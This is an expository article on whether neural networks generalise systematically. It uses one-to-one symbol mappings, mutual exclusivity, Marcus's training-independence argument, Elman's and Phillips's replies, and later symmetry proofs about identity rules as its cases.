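# Systematic generalisation in neural networks: learning one-to-one symbol mappings

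## What a one-to-one rule lets a learner infer

A learner generalises systematically when it correctly predicts cases that it did not see in training but that follow from the structure of the cases it did see. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers have argued since the late 1980s about whether neural networks do this. One of the smallest problems that can test it is learning a one-to-one mapping between symbols, or bijection, in which every input has exactly one output and every output belongs to exactly one input. In a substitution cipher, for example, each letter has one replacement that no other letter shares.

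A learner matching the letters A to E with the colours red, blue, green, yellow and white sees that A goes with red, B with blue, C with green and D with yellow. A person who assumes that the mapping is one-to-one can infer that E goes with white, the only colour left. A neural network trained on the same four pairs can reproduce all of them without error and still predict red for E. Inferring the colour for E correctly requires only the assumption that the mapping is one-to-one and a record of which colours have been used, with no arithmetic or prior knowledge of letters or colours.

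### What a network fits

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and passes on some function of the sum. Training changes the weights.

Symbols have to enter such a network as numbers. The simplest method is one-hot encoding, which represents each symbol as a vector with a 1 in that symbol's position and 0 elsewhere. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Every pair of these vectors is the same distance apart, so the encoding doesn't make A more similar to B than to E.

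At the other end the network computes one score for each possible output. A function called softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example in which six output scores, 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, become the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The probabilities sum to one, so when one output's probability rises, the combined probability of the others falls by the same amount.

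The pairs that the network learns from are its training pairs. For each of them the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. If the fifth output in the example is correct, the loss is −log 0.74, or about 0.3; if the first is correct, it is about 3. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. For the letters and colours the total loss is

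L = −log p(red | A) − log p(blue | B) − log p(green | C) − log p(yellow | D).

E does not occur in this sum, and white affects it only by taking probability away from the right answers. A network with L close to zero may give white a probability of 0.99, 0.2 or 0.001 when E is the input, and L is the same in all three cases. E with white is a held-out pair, which means it is kept out of training and used only for testing. E itself is a novel symbol, because the network has a slot for it but it did not appear in training, whereas A to D are familiar. Since the loss does not determine the network's response to E, the response depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the training data. The encoding, the arrangement of the units, the starting weights and the training procedure can all contribute to it.

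### Four kinds of held-out case

How much a learner can infer depends on which pairs the experimenter holds out. The mapping from letters to colours is arbitrary, since nothing about A makes red suitable for it. Five letters and five colours allow 5! = 120 one-to-one mappings, and knowing four of the pairs rules out 119 of them. A learner that knows the mapping is one-to-one can therefore infer the fifth pair from the other four.

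Now suppose the learner has not seen D's colour either. Yellow and white are both unused, so two bijections remain, and the learner cannot infer which is correct. In general, k missing pairs leave k! possible completions. The learner can conclude that each novel input goes to a different one of the k unused outputs, but it can only guess which.

Some mappings follow a formula, such as f(x) = x, where the output repeats the input. This formula determines every output, and the mapping is one-to-one as a result. A learner that has seen 1 go to 1, 2 to 2 and so on up to 90 can fill in 91 to 100 without guessing if it has found the formula. The ninety pairs do not single out that formula, even if the learner knows the mapping is one-to-one. A function that copies the numbers up to 90 and reverses the rest, so that 91 goes to 100 and 92 to 99, is also one-to-one and fits the pairs equally well.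 The learner also needs some way of recognising that the output 7 is the same thing as the input 7. One-hot codes do not provide this if the experimenter shuffles the output positions.

The last kind of case combines familiar symbols in a new way. A learner knows the responses to "jump", "run" and "run twice", and has to respond to "jump twice". It can infer the answer if each word contributes the same thing wherever it occurs. This inference doesn't need a one-to-one rule, because it would still hold if two words had the same meaning. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) sorts such tests by how new the combination is, using a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner with weak systematicity handles "Mary loves John" if it has already met Mary as subject and John as object in other sentences. A learner with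 strong systematicity also handles words in grammatical positions that they never occupied in training.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made systematicity a test for theories of the mind. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and concluded that thoughts must have parts which the mind can rearrange, a structure that the networks of the day did not have. They applied the test to combinations of words and expressly exempted vocabulary. A person can learn what "cat" refers to without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to, since words are learned one at a time, like entries in a phrase book. An arbitrary symbol mapping is a vocabulary in this sense, and only the one-to-one rule ties its entries together.

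Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted an explanation of why behaviour is systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would produce systematic behaviour, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four rather than three. They argue that neural networks still do not meet this demand for an explanation, and they report that networks also sometimes fail to behave systematically. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more hopeful and points to increasing compositionality in recent networks. Experiments on symbol mappings mostly test behaviour, meaning which output a network gives for a held-out input.

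### Ten missing pairs out of a hundred

When several pairs are missing, a good result is harder to define. In *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, Gandhi and Lake (2019) used 100 inputs and 100 outputs, with 90 pairs in training and 10 held out. They found that trained networks tend to map novel inputs to familiar outputs. To measure this tendency, they defined a mutual exclusivity (ME) score, which is the total probability that the network gives to the novel outputs when shown a novel input, averaged over the held-out pairs.

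The term "mutual exclusivity" comes from research on children. In a 1988 study, Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel showed three-year-olds a familiar object, such as a cup, beside one they had no word for, such as a pair of tongs, and asked for "a dax". The children chose the unnamed object about 80 per cent of the time. Markman and Wachtel explained this by mutual exclusivity, the assumption that an object has only one name. The effect is robust. *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect* (Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, 2020) pooled 48 papers and estimated a large standardised effect (Cohen's d = 1.27). Its cause is less settled. Lewis and colleagues distinguish the effect from the mutual exclusivity assumption because children might instead be reasoning about what the speaker means, or have learned from experience that words seldom share a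 referent. Bilingual children regularly hear two names for one thing, yet *When Language Background Does Not Matter* (Bleijlevens, Ciesla and Behne, 2025) found that bilingual three-year-olds use mutual exclusivity as monolingual ones do.

In the hundred-symbol example, a guesser that spreads its probability evenly gives 0.01 to each output, so the ten novel outputs together receive 0.1, which is its ME score. An ideal learner that knows the one-to-one rule and remembers the ninety pairs gives zero probability to the familiar outputs and 0.1 to each novel one, for an ME score of 1.0.

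Exact accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the learner's first choice is correct. If the mapping is random, the ideal learner has a one in ten chance of being right about each of the ten novel inputs, so it can expect 10 × 1/10 = 1 correct answer. Diaconis, Graham and Spiro (2020) describe the same situation as a card game in *Guessing about Guessing*. A player who guesses the order of n shuffled cards without feedback gets one right on average, whatever n is.

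No strategy improves on this average of one correct answer, but some give more variable results than others. A learner that names the same unused output for all ten inputs always gets exactly one right. A learner that names ten different outputs has a probability of about 0.37 of getting none right and a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of getting all ten right. If the learner sees the correct output after each guess, it can rule that output out for later inputs, and the expected number of correct guesses rises to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. The last guess is then certain to be right because only one output remains.

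An accuracy of 10 per cent on the held-out pairs is as good as anyone can expect in the arbitrary mapping, while for f(x) = x it would mean that the learner had missed the formula. The ME score and exact accuracy can also differ widely. A network that sends every novel input, with full confidence, to a wrong but unused output has an ME score of 1.0 and an accuracy of zero. Another network might give the correct output a probability of 0.2 each time and spread the remaining 0.8 thinly over the ninety familiar outputs. Its first choice would always be right, so its accuracy would be 100 per cent, but its ME score would be 0.2. The two measures converge only when a single pair is missing, because the ME score is then the probability of the right answer.

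A perfect mutual exclusivity (ME) score does not by itself show that a learner follows the one-to-one rule. A learner that gives the same unused output for all ten novel inputs scores 1.0, even though it has broken the rule. A network that responds to every input, including familiar ones, with unused outputs also scores 1.0, which is why Gandhi and Lake require correct answers on the training pairs as well.

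The rule yields only one correct answer in ten, but in this example it halves the cross-entropy loss, which is a fair measure of how much the rule helps. On a held-out pair, the loss is −log 0.01, about 4.6, for the even guesser and −log 0.1, about 2.3, for the ideal learner. The remaining loss comes from uncertainty about which novel output belongs to which novel input, and the training pairs contain no information about that.

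### The rule as an assumption

These inferences assume that the mapping is one-to-one, which the training pairs do not prove. If A maps to red, B to blue, C to green and D to yellow, E could also map to red without contradicting any of those pairs. With five colours available, five functions fit the four pairs, and only one of them is a bijection. With 90 pairs out of 100, 10²⁰ functions fit the data, and only about one in 28 trillion of those is a bijection. A network that predicts red for E is therefore generalising differently from a person who assumes the one-to-one rule, not making a logical mistake.

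People also relax the one-to-one rule in some conditions. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) told adults that the made-up word "dax" meant red and asked them what "zup" meant, with only red and blue to choose from. Of the 22 participants, 18 answered with a single blue, and two more gave some other answer that was not red. This preference weakened when the examples included words that shared a colour, and when participants had six colours to choose from instead of two. With six colours, five were still unnamed, and Lake and colleagues conjecture that exclusion then ruled out so little that participants doubted whether they were meant to use it.

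The assumption can still be reasonable. Suppose a learner initially considers it equally likely that the mapping for the five letters was drawn at random from the 120 bijections or from all 3,125 functions. The four observed pairs have a probability of 1/120 under the first hypothesis and 1/625 under the second. The first hypothesis is therefore about five times as likely as the second, and the probability that E maps to white is 0.87. With ninety pairs the evidence is overwhelming, because a random function would give ninety different outputs with a probability of only about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁹.

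But the calculation works only if the learner's hypotheses already include the one-to-one rule. If it considers only random functions, the pairs it has seen give no information about new ones, so even after ninety pairs with no repeated output, all hundred outputs are still equally likely for the next input.

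## Marcus's argument that networks cannot extend one-to-one functions, 1998 to 2003

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that standard training leaves a neural network in much the same position as a learner that considers only random functions, even when the mapping is as simple as f(x) = x. He developed the argument in *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001).

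Marcus argued against eliminative connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can explain thought and language without any rules that operate on symbols. Such a rule contains a variable, a placeholder that anything of the right kind can fill. For instance, a speaker could form the regular English past tense by adding "-ed" to any verb stem. Marcus accepted that a network might implement rules like this, but he denied that, without them, the networks then popular in psychology could generalise as people do.

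### Functions that memory cannot extend

To make the difference as clear as possible, Marcus focused on what he called universally quantified one-to-one mappings. A mapping is universally quantified if it applies to everything in some class, such as every whole number or every verb stem. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = 2x are universally quantified and one-to-one. A function that gives 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even numbers also applies to every whole number, but it isn't one-to-one.

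In a one-to-one function, every new input needs a new output. A learner sorting numbers into odd and even can answer a new case with one of two responses it has already given many times, so it might succeed by relying on resemblance to earlier cases. For f(x) = x, no response the learner has already given can be correct for a new number. Marcus therefore took success on new inputs to such functions as strong evidence that a learner has an operation defined over a variable. He left open how people handle functions like odd-or-even, where the mechanism is harder to infer.

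An arbitrary pairing of letters with colours does not qualify as a rule, because no formula covers it. Marcus's own example of a mapping without a rule is a table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel. But his explanation of why networks fail on f(x) = x also applies to arbitrary mappings.

### One unit per variable, or many

Whether a network extends f(x) = x to new inputs depends on how the experimenter encodes x. Suppose one input unit takes the number itself as its activation, and a single connection of weight w joins it to an output unit that passes on whatever it receives. The output is then wx. Training on the pair 3 → 3 is enough to set w to 1, and the network then copies 7, 0.5 and 3,252 correctly. Training on 3 → 6 instead would set w to 2, and the network would double every number.

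This network generalises because, unless its weight w is zero, every function it can compute is one-to-one and covers all numbers. For the same reason, it can't learn an arbitrary mapping, such as the one from a person's position in the phone book to their telephone number. Marcus also denied that the network was an alternative to rules, arguing that the input unit acts as a variable, its activation is the variable's current value, and a weight of 1 is an instruction to copy that value.

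Most models in psychology used several units for each variable. A number might have one unit for each binary digit, or a word might have a one-hot code, in which many units represent the single variable "current word". These more flexible networks can represent f(x) = x if each input unit connects only to its own output unit, but with other weights they represent many-to-one or arbitrary functions. Their response to a new input therefore depends on the weights that training produces.

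### The four-bit example

In the book, Marcus illustrates the problem with four training pairs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

The test input is 1111. The people Marcus asked answered 1111. A network with one unit per digit generally answers 1110.

Both answers fit the data, because every training string ends in 0 and the pairs don't show what should happen to a final 1. The rule could be "copy all four digits" or "copy the first three digits and write 0". The second rule isn't one-to-one, since it sends both 1110 and 1111 to 1110. A learner that knew only that the mapping was one-to-one could reject the network's answer, but twelve of the sixteen possible outputs would still be unused. To choose 1111, it would also have to assume that all four columns work the same way.

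Adding more training examples of the same kind does not help. In the 1998 article, Marcus used a network with ten input units, ten hidden units between input and output, and ten output units. It learned to copy all 1,024 ten-digit binary strings when he trained it on all of them. When he trained it only on strings ending in 0 and then gave it ten 1s, it output nine 1s and a 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples did not change this result.

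Marcus described the boundary in terms of a training space, which contains every input each of whose feature values occurred in training. In the four-bit example, 0110 lies inside the training space although it is not a training example, because each of its digits occurred in the same position in some training input. The string 1111 lies outside because no training input ended in 1. Marcus claimed that these networks can extend a one-to-one function inside the training space but never beyond it.

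### Training independence

The reason lies in backpropagation, the method that works out how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose input unit i has activation xᵢ and connects to hidden unit a with weight wₐᵢ. The hidden unit's total input is

sₐ = wₐ₁x₁ + wₐ₂x₂ + …

and one step of training changes the weight by

Δwₐᵢ = −η · (∂E/∂sₐ) · xᵢ

where E is the error and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The last factor is the activation of the input unit. If that unit is 0 in every training example, the change is always 0, and the weight keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. Marcus called this input independence. When the unit finally comes on in the test, it sends the hidden units a signal that training has not shaped at all.

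A similar calculation applies to the output units. Let hₐ be the activation of hidden unit a, oⱼ the activation of output unit j, and tⱼ the target for that output. For the S-shaped activation function that was standard at the time, which keeps activations between 0 and 1, the weight vⱼₐ from the hidden unit to the output unit changes by

Δvⱼₐ = η · (tⱼ − oⱼ) · oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) · hₐ

The equation contains the target and activation of output j but not those of any other output. This property is output independence. Marcus used "training independence" to refer to both properties together.

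In the four-bit example, the target for the last digit is always 0, so training can only lower the weights leading into that output unit. With an output of 0.5, a hidden activation of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the weight by 0.01. The weights keep falling until the output is close to 0. The other three output units learn to match their inputs, but their targets and activations do not appear in the equation that updates the fourth unit's weights.

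Output units do influence each other indirectly, because they share the hidden units and their errors all affect the weights leading into the hidden layer. Marcus replied that even if the hidden units develop a useful code, each output unit still has to learn its own connections to them, and he compared the network to a set of separate classifiers. The equations establish this for the final layer of weights. Marcus also claimed that shared hidden units can never compensate for this, but he relied on the same argument and on simulations. Mathematicians later proved a related limit from the symmetry of the learning procedure.

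The same two properties explain why the network does not learn to pair E with white in the example of letters and colours. The unit for E is off in all four training pairs, so its outgoing weights do not change. The target for white is 0 in all four, so training lowers the activation of the output unit for white. No step in the calculation connects E being new with white being unused. Softmax makes the outputs depend on one another, but training with it still lowers the score of a colour that is never correct.

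### Familiar units and new functions

To test whether the network failed only because one of its units had never been used, Marcus added a fifth input unit to the four-digit network. The network had to copy the four digits when this unit was on and invert them when it was off, turning 1110 into 0001. He trained it to invert all sixteen strings but to copy only those with a 0 in the last position. It still failed when he asked it to copy 1111.

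This time both the input and the output unit for the last digit had been on and off many times during training. But the network had never had to produce a final 1 while copying, and what it had learned about copying the other three digits did not carry over to the fourth. Marcus got the same result in an earlier simulation, where he taught the ten-digit network to copy every string and then to reverse strings that ended in 0. It did not extend reversal to strings that ended in 1.

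People manage this easily with familiar symbols. Given that W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H, they infer that S O C becomes C O S, although neither example contains S, O or C.

Marcus found the same limit in a network that processes language. The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman had designed the simple recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. It keeps track of earlier words by copying the activations of its hidden units into context units and feeding them back at the next step. Marcus trained one, with a separate unit for each word, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", and then gave it "a blicket is a". People tend to complete this with "blicket". Depending on its random starting weights, the network either predicted "rose" or "tulip" or predicted no word strongly. Training it on other sentences containing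 the new word, such as "the bee sniffs the blicket", did not change the result. By Marcus's argument, a network that had learned the pattern for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

### Elman's reply

Elman responded in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998). He pointed out that "outside the training space" could describe two kinds of input. The first is a familiar word in a position where it has not occurred before. Elman considered it important to handle such cases, and his networks could do so. The second is an input with a perceptual feature that the network has never encountered. He agreed that networks fail on these inputs, and thought that they should. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them, and Japanese speakers have difficulty distinguishing r from l. Infants in an experiment,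 however, have already heard most of the features that make up its "new" words.

The comparison with deprived cats fits the four-bit example, where the last input unit had never been on. It doesn't fit the copy-and-invert network or the network trained on sentences about bees sniffing blickets, because the relevant units in those networks had been active. Elman's point about background experience is harder to dismiss, because Marcus's pretraining added only one more task or a few more sentences, whereas an adult has copied, matched and repeated things in many settings.

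For the first meaning, Elman ran a simulation with a small artificial language of 1,030 possible sentences. He trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" never appeared as a direct object. After 5,000 training steps, the network still predicted other human nouns much more strongly than "boy" after "the girl talks to". By 10,000 steps it also predicted "boy". The word had occurred in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so the network came to represent them similarly and to predict "boy" where it predicted the others.

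Marcus answered that this function is not one-to-one. Many words can follow "talks to", and the network succeeds by treating "boy" as another member of a category it has already learned. But only "blicket" correctly completes "a blicket is a", and a resemblance between blickets and roses makes the network more likely to answer "rose".

Marcus and Elman also interpreted the effects of further training differently. In one of Marcus's simulations, a network had learned that John and Bill love both Mary and Susan, and it predicted Mary and Susan about equally after the new phrase "John blickets". Marcus then trained it on "John blickets Susan" alone, and its prediction of Mary declined. A person who heard that sentence repeatedly would not become less willing to accept "John blickets Mary", so Marcus concluded that the network had made the right prediction for the wrong reason. Elman's network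 also stopped predicting "boy" as an object when training continued without the word in that position. Elman considered this sensible, because the longer a common word is missing from a position, the less likely its absence is to be accidental.

Elman also objected to one-hot codes for words. He preferred distributed encodings, in which each word activates several units and different words share some of them. If a new word consists entirely of familiar features, it lies inside the training space. Marcus replied that some new items will have new features whichever encoding the experimenter chooses. He also argued that overlapping output codes cannot express several possibilities at once. If the codes for four words are 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101, then activating the first and last together turns on all four units, and so does activating the middle two. This second objection matters little when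 one output is certain, as with E and white, but it applies when several novel outputs are equally possible.

### Infants and the models of them

Marcus also looked for free generalisation in people too young to have learned explicit rules. In *Rule learning by seven-month-old infants*, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) played infants two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The test sentences used only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and half of them broke the pattern the infant had heard. Marcus and colleagues measured how long the infants looked towards a flashing light while each test sentence played. In the experiment comparing ABA with ABB, 15 of 16 infants looked longer during the sentences that broke the pattern.

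A simple recurrent network could not predict the last syllable of the new sentences, but within about a year other researchers proposed several networks that they believed could explain the result. Marcus reviewed them in *The Algebraic Mind* and argued that the successful ones contained an operation that applied to every syllable. Thomas Shultz, for example, used one unit for each position in the sentence and represented syllables by numbers, with "ga" as 1 and "li" as 3. This is the one-unit-per-variable encoding, in which a single weight can copy any value. Mark Seidenberg and Elman trained their network with an outside teacher that applied the rule by checking whether two syllables were the same.

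The most direct evidence came from Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus, who tested two versions of one network. The version with a short-term memory and a mechanism for comparing the memory's contents with the current syllable reproduced the infants' behaviour, and the version without them did not. Marcus's account of Shultz's model is less certain. Shultz had not published the weights, so Marcus could show only how such a network might work.

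Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes offered a real alternative. Their network had an extra hidden layer, and they froze the weights between the two hidden layers during the test. It could not predict the new sentences at first, but it learned those with the familiar pattern faster than the others. Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao found a case where its predictions differed from a rule's. After learning to match "wo fe wo" to the familiar pattern, the model favoured "fe wo wo" over "fe wo fe", apparently because it predicted "wo" at the end. Infants looked longer at "fe wo wo", as they would if they were following the ABA pattern.

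The infant result has become less certain. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment in four laboratories with 96 infants and the original recordings, and found no difference in looking time. However, *ManyBabies 3* (2025), a larger collaboration on the same question, refers to dozens of studies that have replicated or extended the finding. Marcus's account of backpropagation doesn't depend on what infants do, but his comparison with people needs evidence that people generalise freely. For copying binary strings, that evidence came from informal questions to adults.

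### Phillips on shared weights

Steven Phillips reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?* (1998). He gave networks ordered pairs of names, such as (John, Mary), using one-hot codes. One name, say Mary, never appeared in second position during training. A feedforward network, in which activation passes only from input to output, had separate units for each name in each position. Its unit for Mary in second position therefore received only negative examples, and training on Mary in first position did not help.

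A simple recurrent network did better when it had to repeat the pair in order. It produced both names on the same output units, one after the other, so what it learned about producing "Mary" in one position also applied to the other. It reproduced the missing name correctly in all five runs with 200 randomly drawn training pairs, but its average fell to 76 per cent with 50 pairs.

The network did not repeat this success when Phillips changed the task so that it read a pair and then a question asking for either the first or the second name. With twenty hidden units, it learned all the training examples in each of ten runs, but it never gave the missing name when that name was second in the pair and the question asked for it. The network had to give both kinds of answer at the same point in the sequence, which, according to Phillips's analysis, required separate weights for the two positions.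 Training had supplied no examples for one of these two sets of weights.

### Inferring the last symbol by elimination

The closest parallel to E and white is a learning experiment by Graeme Halford and colleagues, which Phillips used to compare networks with people. Participants saw a meaningless string and a shape, and had to predict another string. The four strings stood for the corners of a square, though nobody told the participants this. One shape meant a horizontal move and the other a vertical move, so there were eight questions. Participants worked through several versions with the same structure but new strings and shapes.

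In a new version, nobody can predict the first two answers, because the experimenter assigns strings to corners arbitrarily. Suppose they show that PEJ with a triangle gives BIP, and SIY with a square gives PEJ. A person who knows the structure can then put PEJ in the top left corner, BIP in the top right and SIY in the bottom left. The fourth string, JAS, appears in neither example, but it must go in the remaining corner. BIP with a square therefore gives JAS, and the other five answers follow. In *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans* (1998), Phillips attributes the placing of the last string to a "one-to-one correspondence principle" between strings and corners.

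People came close to this standard. Phillips and Halford (1997) report in *Systematicity* that twelve participants made an average of 2.00 errors in their first pass through the fourth version. Someone who had noticed only that no string predicts itself and that no question repeats would make about 3.34 errors.

Phillips and Halford then gave a network an easier task. After it had learned one version completely, they erased the three weights leading from one string's input unit and retrained only those weights on seven of the eight questions. The network learned all seven in four of ten runs, but it did not predict the eighth in any of those four. When they erased just one of the three weights, it succeeded in seven of ten runs, so the network could transfer something when it had little left to learn.

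Phillips then worked out how many of the eight answers various designs could predict at best. Phillips derived these limits by reasoning, not by training networks. Each design adds to the one above it.

| Design | Most answers it could predict |
|---|---|
| Hidden weights shared between versions | 0 |
| Only four possible hidden states for the strings | 4 |
| Two-way connections between strings and hidden units | 5 |
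| Weight changes that enforce one-to-one correspondence | 6 |

With four hidden states, each output unit still needs one example in which its string is the right answer, so four examples are necessary and four answers remain to predict. Two-way connections let a string learned as an input also serve as an output, so the network needs one fewer example. But a string that has not appeared could still belong to any of the four corners, even when other strings occupy three of them.

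The last design removes this limit by making the change in one weight depend on others. When training strengthens the connection between PEJ and its corner, normalisation weakens PEJ's connections to the other corners and that corner's connections to the other strings. Suppose the four weights of every unit must add up to zero, and each matched connection has reached 1. If normalisation reduces a matched unit's other three weights equally, each is −1/3. JAS then has three connections of −1/3 to occupied corners, so its connection to the free corner must be 1, even though JAS has never appeared in training. The same procedure would connect E to white.

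A year later, Phillips judged shared weights slightly more favourably. The 1999 abstract of *Systematic minds, unsystematic models* reports that networks with shared weights can transfer some learning, though less than people do.

### What a network can represent and what it learns

Despite these failures, a network can represent the function. In the four-bit network, someone could set the weights by hand, connecting each input unit to its own output unit with a weight of 10 and giving each output unit a constant input of −5. With the S-shaped activation function, the output would be about 0.993 for a 1 and 0.007 for a 0, so the network would copy all sixteen strings almost perfectly, including the four used in training. But other weights fit those four pairs as well, and backpropagation from random starting weights leads to those instead. Marcus stated explicitly that his argument concerned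 learning and that each function he discussed could be represented by some network.

Marcus considered a suggestion to pass the digits one at a time through a network with a single input unit and a single output unit. The same weight then copies every digit, so what the network learns from the first three positions also applies to the fourth. Marcus accepted that this network would generalise, but he objected to calling it an alternative to rules. He regarded it as an implementation of the symbolic instruction "copy each digit in turn", carried out mostly by the mechanism that moves along the string.

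Sharing a weight in this way solves the copying problem, which requires the network to treat every position alike. It does not solve the problem of E and white, which requires elimination, so the network must keep track of which outputs other inputs have taken. Phillips's normalisation keeps track of these outputs by abandoning the principle that each connection learns only from the two units it joins. Distributed encodings replace separate symbols with shared features, but the experimenter then has to explain where those features come from. In *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, Phillips argues that assuming such similarity in advance is not a general explanation of systematic generalisation.

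Marcus knew of attempts to develop less local learning rules and thought them worth pursuing, but he doubted that any would succeed without building in variables from the start. The equations for backpropagation don't apply to other learning rules, so his evidence for this doubt was that nobody had yet produced a rule that succeeded without built-in variables.

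## Proofs that symmetry and encoding limit what can be learned, 2016 and after

Marcus's argument from training independence tracked changes in individual weights, leaving some doubt about what shared hidden units might do. Tupper and Shahriari analysed the whole learner in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016). Their theorem holds for any number of hidden layers and has a one-line proof. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper simplified the theorem in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020), and in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) they worked out which training methods it covers.

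All three papers are about identity effects, rules that depend on whether two parts of something are the same. For example, English speakers can say "salad salad" to mean an ordinary lettuce salad and not a fruit salad, and a listener has to notice that the two words are identical. In the simplest version, a learner hears that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones, and then has to rate YY and YZ.

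Brugiapaglia and colleagues expect most people to immediately call YY good and YZ bad. Tupper and Shahriari knew of no one who had run this exact experiment, but people do extend similar rules to new sounds in experiments with artificial languages. Like copying, rating words requires recognising a novel symbol when it occurs a second time, although it is not a one-to-one task, because many words receive the same rating.

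### The theorem

Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be a transformation that turns words into other words, and let τ(D) be the data after τ has changed every word and left the ratings alone. The theorem has two conditions:

- τ(D) = D, so the transformation leaves the training data as they were.
- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so transforming the training data and the test word together makes no difference to the rating.

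It follows that

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The first step replaces D with τ(D), which is the same data, and the second step follows from the condition on the learner. The learner therefore gives w and τ(w) the same rating.

For the two-letter words, let τ swap Y and Z when either is the second letter of a word, and change nothing else. None of the eight training words contains Y or Z, so τ leaves the data unchanged. But it turns YY into YZ, so a learner that meets the second condition must give YY and YZ the same rating, a. If the correct ratings are 1 and 0, the squared errors are (1 − a)² and a², at least one of which is 1/4 or more.

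Adding more words made from the letters A to X does not help, because τ leaves those unchanged too. If the bad word AY were added, the theorem would no longer apply to the data, since τ turns AY into AZ. The learner could then treat Y and Z differently, but not necessarily correctly.

Networks start from random weights, so their ratings vary from one training run to the next. Tupper and Shahriari proved that w and τ(w) have the same average rating, and Brugiapaglia and colleagues proved that their ratings have the same distribution. One network may rate YY above YZ, but another is just as likely to do the reverse.

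### Which training methods meet the conditions

A feedforward network first multiplies the code for a word, w, by a weight matrix, C, and its later computations depend on w only through the product Cw. With one-hot codes for 26 letters, a two-letter word is a list of 52 numbers, in which entries 51 and 52 represent Y and Z as the second letter. Swapping these two entries in every word leaves Cw unchanged if columns 51 and 52 of C are also swapped.

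The random starting weights in the two columns come from the same distribution, so the network is equally likely to start with them in either order. Exchanging the data exchanges the same two columns in the gradient for C, so each step of gradient descent preserves the correspondence. After any number of steps, training on the exchanged data therefore produces the same network with the two columns exchanged, and this network gives the exchanged test word the same rating that the original network gives the original word.

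If another transformation, given by a matrix T, acts on the words, C has to become CT⁻¹ to compensate, but the gradient for C is multiplied by Tᵀ, the transpose of T. Gradient updates keep the compensated matrix equal to CT⁻¹ when Tᵀ = T⁻¹, which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them.

The proof for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, covers fewer transformations. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, and a rotation mixes the weights. The proof therefore works only for signed permutations, which reorder the entries of a vector and may reverse some of their signs.

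Penalties on large weights also matter. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and orthogonal transformations leave that sum unchanged. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, which signed permutations leave unchanged but rotations generally change.

| Training method | Transformations for which the proof works |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without an L2 penalty | Orthogonal |
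| Adam, with or without an L2 penalty | Signed permutations |
| Exact minimum of the loss with an L2 penalty | Orthogonal |
| Exact minimum of the loss with an L1 penalty | Signed permutations |
| Exact minimum of the loss without a penalty | Any invertible linear transformation |

The results in the last three rows assume that only one set of weights minimises the loss, which Brugiapaglia and colleagues admit is unlikely for a real network.

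Whether exchanging Y and Z is one of these transformations depends on the encoding. With one-hot codes, the exchange is a permutation, so every row of the table applies. If the codes are random vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the exchange is a reflection, and the proofs cover gradient descent and L2 penalties but not Adam or L1 penalties. If each letter's code has three of its 26 bits set to 1, the exchange is generally not orthogonal, and only the last row of the table applies.

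Even with such overlapping codes, Brugiapaglia and colleagues could construct inputs on which the network fails. The codes of 24 training letters occupy at most 24 of the 26 dimensions, so there are two new vectors, α and β, at right angles to all of them and to each other. A network trained by gradient descent cannot rate (α, α) differently from (α, β). This is weaker evidence of failure than the result for YY and YZ, because α and β probably do not represent any letters.

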